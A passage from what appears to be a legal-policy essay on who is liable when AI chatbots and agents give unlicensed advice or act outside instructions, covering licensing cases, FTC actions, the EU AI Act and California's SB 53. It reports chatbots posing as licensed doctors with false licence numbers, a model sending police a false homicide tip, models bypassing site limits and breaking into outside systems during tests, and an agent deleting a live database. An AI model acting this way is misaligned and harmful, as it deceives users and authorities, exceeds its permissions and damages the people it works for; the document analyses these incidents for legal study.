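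The lower court had found nine violations in each customer's case. It had fined Frankfort for them, ordered it to refund a year's fees to its customers in northern California, and banned it from preparing petitions there. The appeals court upheld all of this. The maximum fine is now $500 per violation, according to *Negrette v. Pham*, a 2025 order of the same court, and a judge must triple it if the preparer concealed its identity. With tripling, nine violations could cost a preparer $13,500 for one customer who had paid $219.

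Frankfort could have followed the rules for petition preparers by signing the forms and doing nothing beyond typing. To comply with the ban on practising law without a licence, it would have needed to bring in a lawyer. A website with no owner could not have followed either rule, and "Not Applicable" would have been close to the truth because there would have been no preparer to sign.

### DoNotPay and the law on deception

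DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", faced both kinds of accusation. The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, began investigating it for unauthorised practice in November 2021. Two months later the chief executive promised to drop the "robot lawyer" description, but the company kept using it. In June 2023 the Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice, and DoNotPay replied that it had removed its tools for generating legal documents from its website.

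This history comes from the *Complaint* of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC, which does not license lawyers, accused DoNotPay of deceiving customers. Subscribers paid $36 every two months for a service that DoNotPay said could apply the law to their circumstances and produce "ironclad" letters. According to the FTC, a customer who wanted to sue for assault could enter only a short phrase about what had happened and receive a half-page letter demanding money. Another feature supposedly checked a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. The company had employed no lawyers to test the legal features and had not tested most of their output for accuracy. Its website also displayed praise attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, which a high-school student had written for the newspaper's site for young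 contributors.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and email people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years it may not claim that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional unless it has reliable evidence based on the expertise of people in that field.

An FTC order against unsupported claims lets a chatbot company comply by testing its product and advertising only what the tests support, an option that licensing law does not offer. But the duty to test depends on what the company claims, so a company that says nothing about the quality of its legal advice would have no duty under the order to test it. Two advocacy groups asked for more, including disclaimers and independent audits. The FTC (2025) refused, answering that its ban on unsupported claims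 was enough.

### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

Pennsylvania has used its medical licensing law against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, describes how an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, which the site described as a "Doctor of psychiatry". He wrote that he felt sad and empty, and the chatbot suggested an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then said it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

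Pennsylvania asks the court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine unlawfully. It does not have to show that anyone was hurt, because the statute prohibits offering to practise without a licence. It is less clear who made the offer. The law firm Dechert notes that a user created Emilie, and the site has more than 18 million such characters. The state argues that the company broke the law by "allowing" the character to pose as a doctor. This is reasonable, because the company runs the model that wrote the replies and could block claims to hold a licence, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of practising medicine.

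The problem extends beyond one company. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that a journalist who had listed ten popular companion chatbots got false Pennsylvania licence numbers from bots on five other sites. For some of these bots, the journalist first had to write the doctor's personality, so they were following a user's instructions.

The Pennsylvania court does not appear to have ruled, and Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. According to its *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company hopes to sell the business under court supervision and will close the platform if it finds no suitable buyer. Bankruptcy usually pauses private lawsuits but not government actions to enforce regulations, so Pennsylvania can probably still seek its order. A buyer that kept the doctor characters would break the same law as soon as it took over, whether or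 not a court had ruled against the seller.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026 over legal help that ChatGPT had given Graciela Dela Torre. She had settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. Nippon's complaint (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, and abuse of process. According to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the complaint alleges that she used ChatGPT to file 21 motions and then, after the judge refused to reopen the case, to start a new one. Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

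RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. Saying that ChatGPT is not a lawyer does not help OpenAI much, because only non-lawyers can commit unauthorised practice. The claim that it does not practise law is stronger, because Frankfort had sold its program as a legal expert, whereas ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that Dela Torre chose to use for law. But if the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT wrote arguments for her particular case, which goes well beyond choosing an exemption from a list. *Reynoso* does not settle whether the marketing or the personal advice matters more, since Fletcher relied on both.

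Two other suits concern medicine. In one, a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. In the other, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that this was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

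State governments have mostly preferred consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI under it in June 2026, and at least six more states followed on 14 October (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). By late October no court had ruled on any of those suits or found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

### State laws on AI therapy and professional titles

Legislatures have begun to write rules that mention AI directly. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These laws do not all put the duty on the same party.

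Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Under the Act, no individual, corporation or other entity may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's written consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions on its own. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Self-help material that does not claim to be therapy is exempt, so a general-purpose chatbot arguably falls outside the Act even if people regularly confide in it.

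Nevada's 2025 law bars AI providers from claiming that a system can provide professional mental health care, and from supplying a system specifically programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. The penalty is up to $15,000.

Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from using words, in its advertising or in the system's own output, that imply that a licensed human is providing health care. The boards that license health professionals enforce the rule. It would be easy to apply to a chatbot like Emilie, because nobody would have to decide whether a conversation amounted to practising medicine. When Nippon sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would let affected users sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

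These laws make it easier to identify who is responsible than the older licensing statutes do, since a court need not decide whether a software company "practises" law or medicine. They are still written for services offered by a developer, deployer or business.

### Free speech and access to advice

Legal and medical advice consists mostly of words, so licensing it raises a First Amendment problem, as it did with Lowe's newsletters. A chatbot that explains eviction law to a tenant provides information that a library book or a well-informed friend is also allowed to provide. It may also be the only help available. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received too little help or none for 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. Banning chatbots would not get these people a consultation with a lawyer. In a 2010 critique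 of *Reynoso*, summarised by the A2J Clinic Library, Taiwo Oriola raised the constitutional and procedural rights of litigants.

The case law gives this objection some support. In 2018, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection, though it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that happens to involve speech. In 2022 a federal judge temporarily stopped New York from enforcing its ban on the unauthorised practice of law against Upsolve, a non-profit that trains non-lawyers to advise others on debt-collection suits. An appeals court set that order aside in 2025 and told the judge to apply a less demanding test.

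Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of them proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She agreed, however, that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. According to Moen, the parties settled and the case ended in October 2026 without a final answer. Users' right to receive speech would not depend on who owned the chatbot, so they might be able to invoke it on behalf of an ownerless agent.

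The best-known reply comes from Justice White's opinion in *Lowe*. White thought that a person who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgement about that client's needs is practising a profession, for which the state may require a licence. Licensing also has a practical use, because clients often cannot tell good advice from bad, and a licence gives them someone to complain about, sue or have struck off. If a doctor had drawn up the schedule in the epilepsy case, a medical board could have investigated.

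White's line protects general information but not tailored advice, which is what makes a chatbot useful to someone who cannot afford a lawyer. The free-speech objection is weak when a chatbot invents a licence number, because the Constitution does not protect fraud and users lose nothing of value when the lie stops. It is much stronger against a ban on an honest chatbot whose advice is usually right. For such a chatbot, a requirement to test the advice and publish the results would protect people better than a licence that no software can obtain.

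### The five questions applied to professional licensing

1. The trigger is a function, such as giving personal legal advice, or a claim to be licensed to perform it. Under deception law it is a false or unsupported claim.
2. The duty-bearer is the business that offers the service. The newer state laws name developers, deployers or AI providers, and Illinois adds the therapists who use AI.
3. Officials reached all the companies described here, although Frankfort ignored several lawsuits and Character Technologies is now bankrupt. With no business behind the chatbot, the older and newer laws alike lack a defendant.
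4. A company can remove false titles, test its claims or put a licensed person in charge. No chatbot can comply with a licensing law by itself.
5. Refunds, fines and injunctions work against a seller. Against an ownerless agent, a court could still reject the documents it drafted, and a pharmacist could refuse a prescription it wrote. Nobody stands in a similar position when a chatbot advises a patient to stop taking a drug.

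## Companies whose agents act outside their instructions

Some of the companies in the last two sections argued that nothing their software did required a licence. An operator can also admit that something went wrong but argue that the software acted alone. Judges and regulators have mostly rejected this argument so far. But rejecting it does not prove that the operator broke a rule, and some rules require an intention that nobody had.

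### An airline blames its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

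In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that the chatbot was part of the website. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, but Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. He awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

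*Who Owns the Agent?*, an article on company governance, overstates the ruling when it summarises it as "if it acts on your website, it is your responsibility". The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers had to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. The decision also does not bind other courts.

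### Amazon's suit over a shopping agent

Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which dealt with the airline's own customers, a shopping agent acts for its user on other companies' websites, so its developer can say that the user is responsible. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025. According to Baker McKenzie's June 2026 summary of the case, Amazon alleged that the agent entered password-protected parts of its site through customers' accounts and disguised its activity as ordinary human browsing. Perplexity replied that the agent worked for the customer and needed only the customer's permission.

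In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's AI agent. She thought Amazon was likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and under California's equivalent. She did not accept, at that stage, that an AI agent automatically inherits its user's right to enter a website. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) supports her view. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the account holders had given it permission. Perplexity appealed, and by June a stay had suspended the injunction, so the question was still open.

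Perplexity's argument has some merit as competition policy. A customer may ask a friend to do the shopping, and a shop that can exclude every outside agent can push customers towards its own assistant and advertisements. But the shop also has to deal with fraud and security problems caused by automated visitors it cannot identify. Neither company claimed that the agent had acted alone, because Perplexity had built it to log in and shop.

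### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Anderson (2026) reports in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that on 18 July the model filled in the site's form to say that it might have information about one of the murders, although it had none.

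Philadelphia police did not notice the false homicide tip until Anthropic found it and told them on 7 October, 81 days after the company's model had sent it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to discover the tip, so most of the delay came before Anthropic knew. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They said in a statement that companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

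Saying that the model went outside its instructions is generous to Anthropic, because the design of the test was at least as much to blame as the model. Nobody asked the model to contact the police, but the test required it to carry out tasks on randomly chosen live websites, and some websites have forms that people should not fill in as an exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, describes other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form or worked around a restriction on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web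 access for its internal evaluations. Anyone running such a test could have done this beforehand.

Other incidents that year did more damage, and it was harder to say who was responsible. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, after OpenAI failed to isolate the agents properly.

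In April a coding agent used by PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database while trying to fix a login problem. Cursor made the agent, Anthropic made the model, and a cloud company held the data. A rule that always blamed the business using the agent would have left PocketOS to bear its own loss. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, argues that calling an agent "rogue" does not explain how it acquired the power to cause harm. He would look instead at who designed its instructions, who granted its authority and who controlled the evidence. In the PocketOS case, the answers would probably include more than one company.

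### Which duties applied to the tip

Several laws come close to covering the Philadelphia tip, but none fits it well:

- Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.
- A negligence claim needs damage, and the police suffered almost none. Even if detectives had spent a week on the tip, US courts often refuse to let public bodies recover the cost of ordinary police work.
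- Consumer law protects customers, and the police were not Anthropic's customers.
- Hacking laws cover access without permission, but the form was open to the public.

No general US law appears to require a company to tell the police that its software has sent a false report, either. Breach notification laws mainly cover leaked personal data. The police learned about the tip because Anthropic looked for it and chose to tell them.

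### What regulators and legislators have answered

On 25 September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies were describing agents in human terms to avoid liability for outcomes the companies had caused. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson compared an agent to a tool. When a tool does what someone told it to, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He thought it was too early for new laws. Within days, news reports said that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls, customer data and agents that operated outside their test environments.

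Ferguson has not usually favoured action against AI companies. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, and the agency later cancelled the order under his leadership. The two positions are compatible because Rytr's users would have posted the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents themselves.

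His comparison works best for a tool that does what its user wants. When a machine does something else, a court normally asks whether the operator was careful or the product defective, and the comparison doesn't help with either question. Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's insistence that "audit trails tell the real story" will in practice require companies to record who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. This is sensible advice, but Ferguson's speech is not a binding rule. To act against an unfair practice, the FTC must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. It can also enforce the safety commitments that leading AI developers made at the White House that week, because a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving people. But, as with DoNotPay's advertising, that duty exists only because the company chose to make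 the promise.

In Britain, four regulators responded jointly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commission (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the communications regulator Ofcom. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), published on 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November, DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers on what the regulators expect of companies that bring such agents to market. Both documents explain the law without changing it. The FCA's own contribution was the position on licensing described earlier.

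The CMA has been the most explicit about responsibility. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, says a business is responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, and a business may also have to compensate its customers.

The CMA applied this approach when Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK on 24 November. Meta had already changed its terms to make them fairer after several weeks of discussion with the regulator. In its statement on the launch, the CMA (2026) warned suppliers that their terms should not surprise customers about who is responsible if something goes wrong. A company could easily write a clause that makes the customer accept whatever the agent does, which would revive the excuse that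 Air Canada tried.

The CMA also expects suppliers to give customers easy control over an agent's access and autonomy, and encourages customers to match the settings to the risks they are willing to accept. This protects users, but in a later dispute a supplier could argue that a customer who chose the most autonomous setting accepted the consequences. That argument would be weak if the supplier had not clearly explained what the setting did.

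Data protection law leads to a similar answer. In October the ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the ICO has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents, and has found nobody in breach. The same announcement acknowledged that current methods of training large models make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law. The ICO has raised this with the government, so it is not claiming that existing law resolves every issue.

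A California law passed in 2025 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the claimant's share of the fault.

Suppose a false tip like the one in Philadelphia had named an innocent man in California, and police had arrested him. If he sued the developer, it could not defend itself by saying that the model had chosen to send the tip. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the tip, or that careless police work caused the arrest. The law does not create a duty, and the man would still have to prove that the developer had been negligent. If several companies had contributed to the agent, none of them could blame the AI, but they could still blame one another.

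The CMA compares agents to employees, but employers are usually not liable for what their staff do on private errands, only for what they do in the course of their work. A company could therefore argue that its agent had gone beyond its job, which is another form of the autonomy defence. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, avoids this problem by treating a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, which leaves no equivalent of an employee's private errand.

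Contract law leaves more room for argument. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 provides that a contract remains valid even if an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If a shopping agent orders 40 chairs instead of four, a court still has to decide whether the order is attributable to the customer, which may depend on what authority the customer appeared to have given the agent.

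### Offences that require intent

Stan (2026) observed in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would have been clear if a person had carried out the summer's break-ins. The CFAA punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to the creators.

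Prosecutors usually show a company's intent through an employee's intent, which is difficult when an agent acts outside its instructions. If the engineers meant to run a test inside a closed environment, none of them intended the agent to enter another company's computers. The agent did enter them, but the law does not recognise software as a person who can intend anything.

Perplexity has no such excuse, because it meant its agent to enter Amazon accounts. The CFAA therefore applies much more readily to a company whose agent works as designed than to one whose agent breaks in unexpectedly, even if the unexpected break-in does more damage. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting hacking that involves AI agents, but it concerns people who use agents for a criminal or unlawful purpose, so it does not address accidents.

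Repeated incidents should make it easier to hold companies liable for carelessness. Anthropic reported security incidents in July and September and milder cases in October, so it would struggle to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. Those reports would strengthen a negligence claim and might support a charge under a law that requires only recklessness. They would not prove that the company intended to enter a particular computer.

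Other duties are strict, meaning that a company breaches them if the forbidden thing happens, whatever it intended. A trading service that operates without registration breaks the rule even if nobody meant to, and the FTC can act against a misleading claim without proving that the company meant to mislead. The autonomy defence fails here because the operator's state of mind is irrelevant. Duties of care, such as the one in *Moffatt* and those in much of data security law, fall between strict duties and intent-based offences, and require companies to take reasonable precautions. An agent's autonomy can count against its operator under these duties, because it is reasonable to expect more safeguards around an agent that can act without approval.

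Legislators could close the gap by making every duty strict, but a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would then pay the same as a careless one. Automatic fines would also give companies a reason not to look for incidents, and the Philadelphia police would have learned nothing if Anthropic had not looked. Requiring companies to keep logs and report incidents, with lower penalties for those that come forward, would reduce that problem.

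There is also good reason to keep requiring intent in criminal law, since hacking can lead to prison and it would be unjust to imprison an engineer for a break-in she neither wanted nor knew about. It makes more sense to reserve prison for people who intended the harm, and to base fines and compensation on strict duties or duties of care.

### The five questions applied to operators' agents

1. The trigger is usually an activity or its result, such as giving customers false information or using personal data. Hacking laws add a requirement of intent, which an accident does not meet.
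2. The duty-bearer is normally the business that runs the agent, even if another company supplied it. California's law also stops developers and those who modify a system from blaming the AI.
3. Courts and regulators could reach all these companies easily. Detecting the conduct was harder, since the police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them.
4. An operator can limit what an agent has access to, keep logs and shut it down, as Anthropic did when it cut off live web access. It cannot guarantee that a model will never depart from its instructions.
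5. Compensation worked for Moffatt, and regulators can impose fines or press for fairer terms. An injunction suits an agent that behaves as designed, like Perplexity's. All of these remedies need an operator, and barring the autonomy defence achieves nothing if nobody is there to raise it.

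## AI laws that regulate supply-chain roles and AI laws that regulate large developers

The disputes in the last section arose mostly under general law, such as the rules on negligence, hacking and misleading customers, but legislators have also passed laws specifically for AI. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by position in the supply chain, mainly to providers and deployers. California and New York instead regulate the few companies that train the most powerful models. Under both approaches, some company upstream of an ownerless agent may still have duties, but not the ones the missing operator would have had.

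### Who has duties under the EU AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text of the Act as it has stood since July 2026. A provider supplies an AI system or general-purpose model under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal and non-professional use. Either can be a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". "Other body" might cover a DAO, but hardly an agent that acts alone.

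The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which the Act identifies largely by their purpose, such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit or pricing life insurance. The Act therefore assigns duties by supply-chain role and sets how demanding they are by the system's purpose. Investment advice is not on the high-risk list, but according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an agent that gives it has to comply with the EU's separate investment law.

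The provider of a high-risk system must assess it against the Act's requirements before release, put its own name and contact address on it, register it and keep its documents for ten years. If the system breaks the rules, the provider must correct, withdraw or disable it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it may be dangerous. Most breaches can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

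A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A shop would meet the third condition if it bought a general office assistant and used it to rank job applicants. The original provider would then stop being the provider of that system. It would still have to share documents and known failures with the shop, unless it had clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

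These rules assume that a person makes the change, but an agent's behaviour can also shift as it accumulates information. *AI Agents Under EU Law* examines when this drift amounts to a substantial modification, and concludes that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Its provider should therefore not have released it. That conclusion helps in deciding whether to release an agent, but it does not make anyone else the provider once the original one has gone.

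A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before supplying a high-risk system there. Authorities can deal with the representative instead of the provider, which makes a foreign company much easier to reach. But the representative mostly holds documents and passes on information. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the authorities, which leaves them without a representative to deal with.

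The Act treats an agent and the model it runs on separately, and the two often have different providers. The maker of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its maker must also evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The maker of an open model need not supply the documentation or appoint a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

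### When the duties apply

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules. One reason was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one of these standards had appeared by then. The main dates are:

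- 2 February 2025: the definitions and the first bans on particular uses of AI.
- 2 August 2025: the duties on makers of general-purpose models. Makers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027.
- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules, including the European Commission's power to fine model makers.
- 2 December 2026: the bans that the amendments added.
- 2 December 2027: the rules for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as credit scoring.
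- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly, with an exception for systems meant for public authorities. If someone released a credit-scoring agent in early 2027 and then abandoned it, and its design never changed, nobody would have the provider's or deployer's high-risk duties for it.

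### What is missing when nobody deploys the agent

Without a deployer, nobody has to oversee the agent, read its logs or suspend it. The duty to suspend matters most because it is the only one of the deployer's duties that would stop the agent.

An ownerless agent's customers might count as its deployers. If an employer relies on the agent to rank applicants, a regulator could argue that the employer is the deployer because it is using an AI system in its business. The employer might reply that it has no authority over a service it cannot configure, but it can at least stop using the rankings. Private individuals who use an agent for their own tax returns are not deployers, so an agent that serves only consumers may have no deployer.

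The agent's provider keeps its duties if authorities can find it. It can disable the agent if it kept a remote switch, but it may be unable to if it gave away copies. The Act requires EU countries to make rules that keep a provider's documents available if it goes bankrupt or closes, and it requires a deployer that cannot reach the provider to report serious incidents itself. These rules help little if the deployer is missing too. National authorities also have general powers over dangerous products sold online, and as a last resort they can require internet companies to restrict access to a website that offers one.

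Two exemptions may mean that nobody has duties under the Act for an agent from the start. The Act does not cover open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules, which apply, for example, to systems that talk to people. It also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh might claim this exemption if he ran it as a hobby, though publishing an article that attacks a stranger is hard to describe as purely personal.

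### The argument for regulating large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover the companies that develop it rather than particular models or uses. Ball joined the White House as an adviser after writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

Their case against regulating models focuses on the usual threshold, the computing power used in training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That month OpenAI introduced o1, which gives better answers when given more computing time. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Training compute is also hard to count, because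 lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

Other risks come from how a company operates rather than from its model's properties. A company may let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. Careless testing arrangements also contributed to the break-ins during security tests in 2026.

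Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulating uses would work, because a user cannot detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and they think such rules can be very burdensome. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, among other things. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

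They offer a sample rule that would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Like Borio and colleagues on banks, they argue that the danger comes from the combination of a firm's activities, so a regulator should look at the whole firm. They contrast banks with drug manufacturers, whose products regulators approve one at a time because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

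A company might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to treat such subsidiaries as one company, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to models well behind the frontier.

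That concession matters for ownerless agents because an agent that has to pay its own bills has good reason to use a cheap open model, whose maker may spend far less than $1 billion. The proposal also addresses the risks of developing frontier AI and leaves misuse such as fraud to other laws, so even a covered developer would not take on the duties of a broker or tax preparer when an agent does that work.

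### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), combines the two kinds of threshold. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

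Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Breaking the law can bring civil penalties.

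A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident may involve a model evading the control of its developer or user, committing a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. This wording avoids the difficulty with hacking laws described in the last section, because nobody has to show that the software or its maker intended anything.

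In SB 53, unlike in the AI Act, "deploy" means making a model available to others, so the developer is the one who deploys it. People and businesses that use the model have no duties under the provisions on risk plans and incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two as a guide to where US policy may be heading. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Under the terms announced at the time, large developers would publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

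### Two ownerless agents under these laws

Suppose an agent drafts wills for a fee, using a model rented from a large American developer, and nobody runs the agent any more. Under SB 53, the developer still has to follow its risk plan and publish its reports, but it has no duty to check the wills. If somebody lost an inheritance because of a badly drafted will, that would not be a critical safety incident, which generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Under the AI Act, the developer would likewise keep its duties for the model, while whoever had supplied the agent would have the duties for the agent. The developer could stop the agent by closing the agent's account, but neither law specifically requires this.

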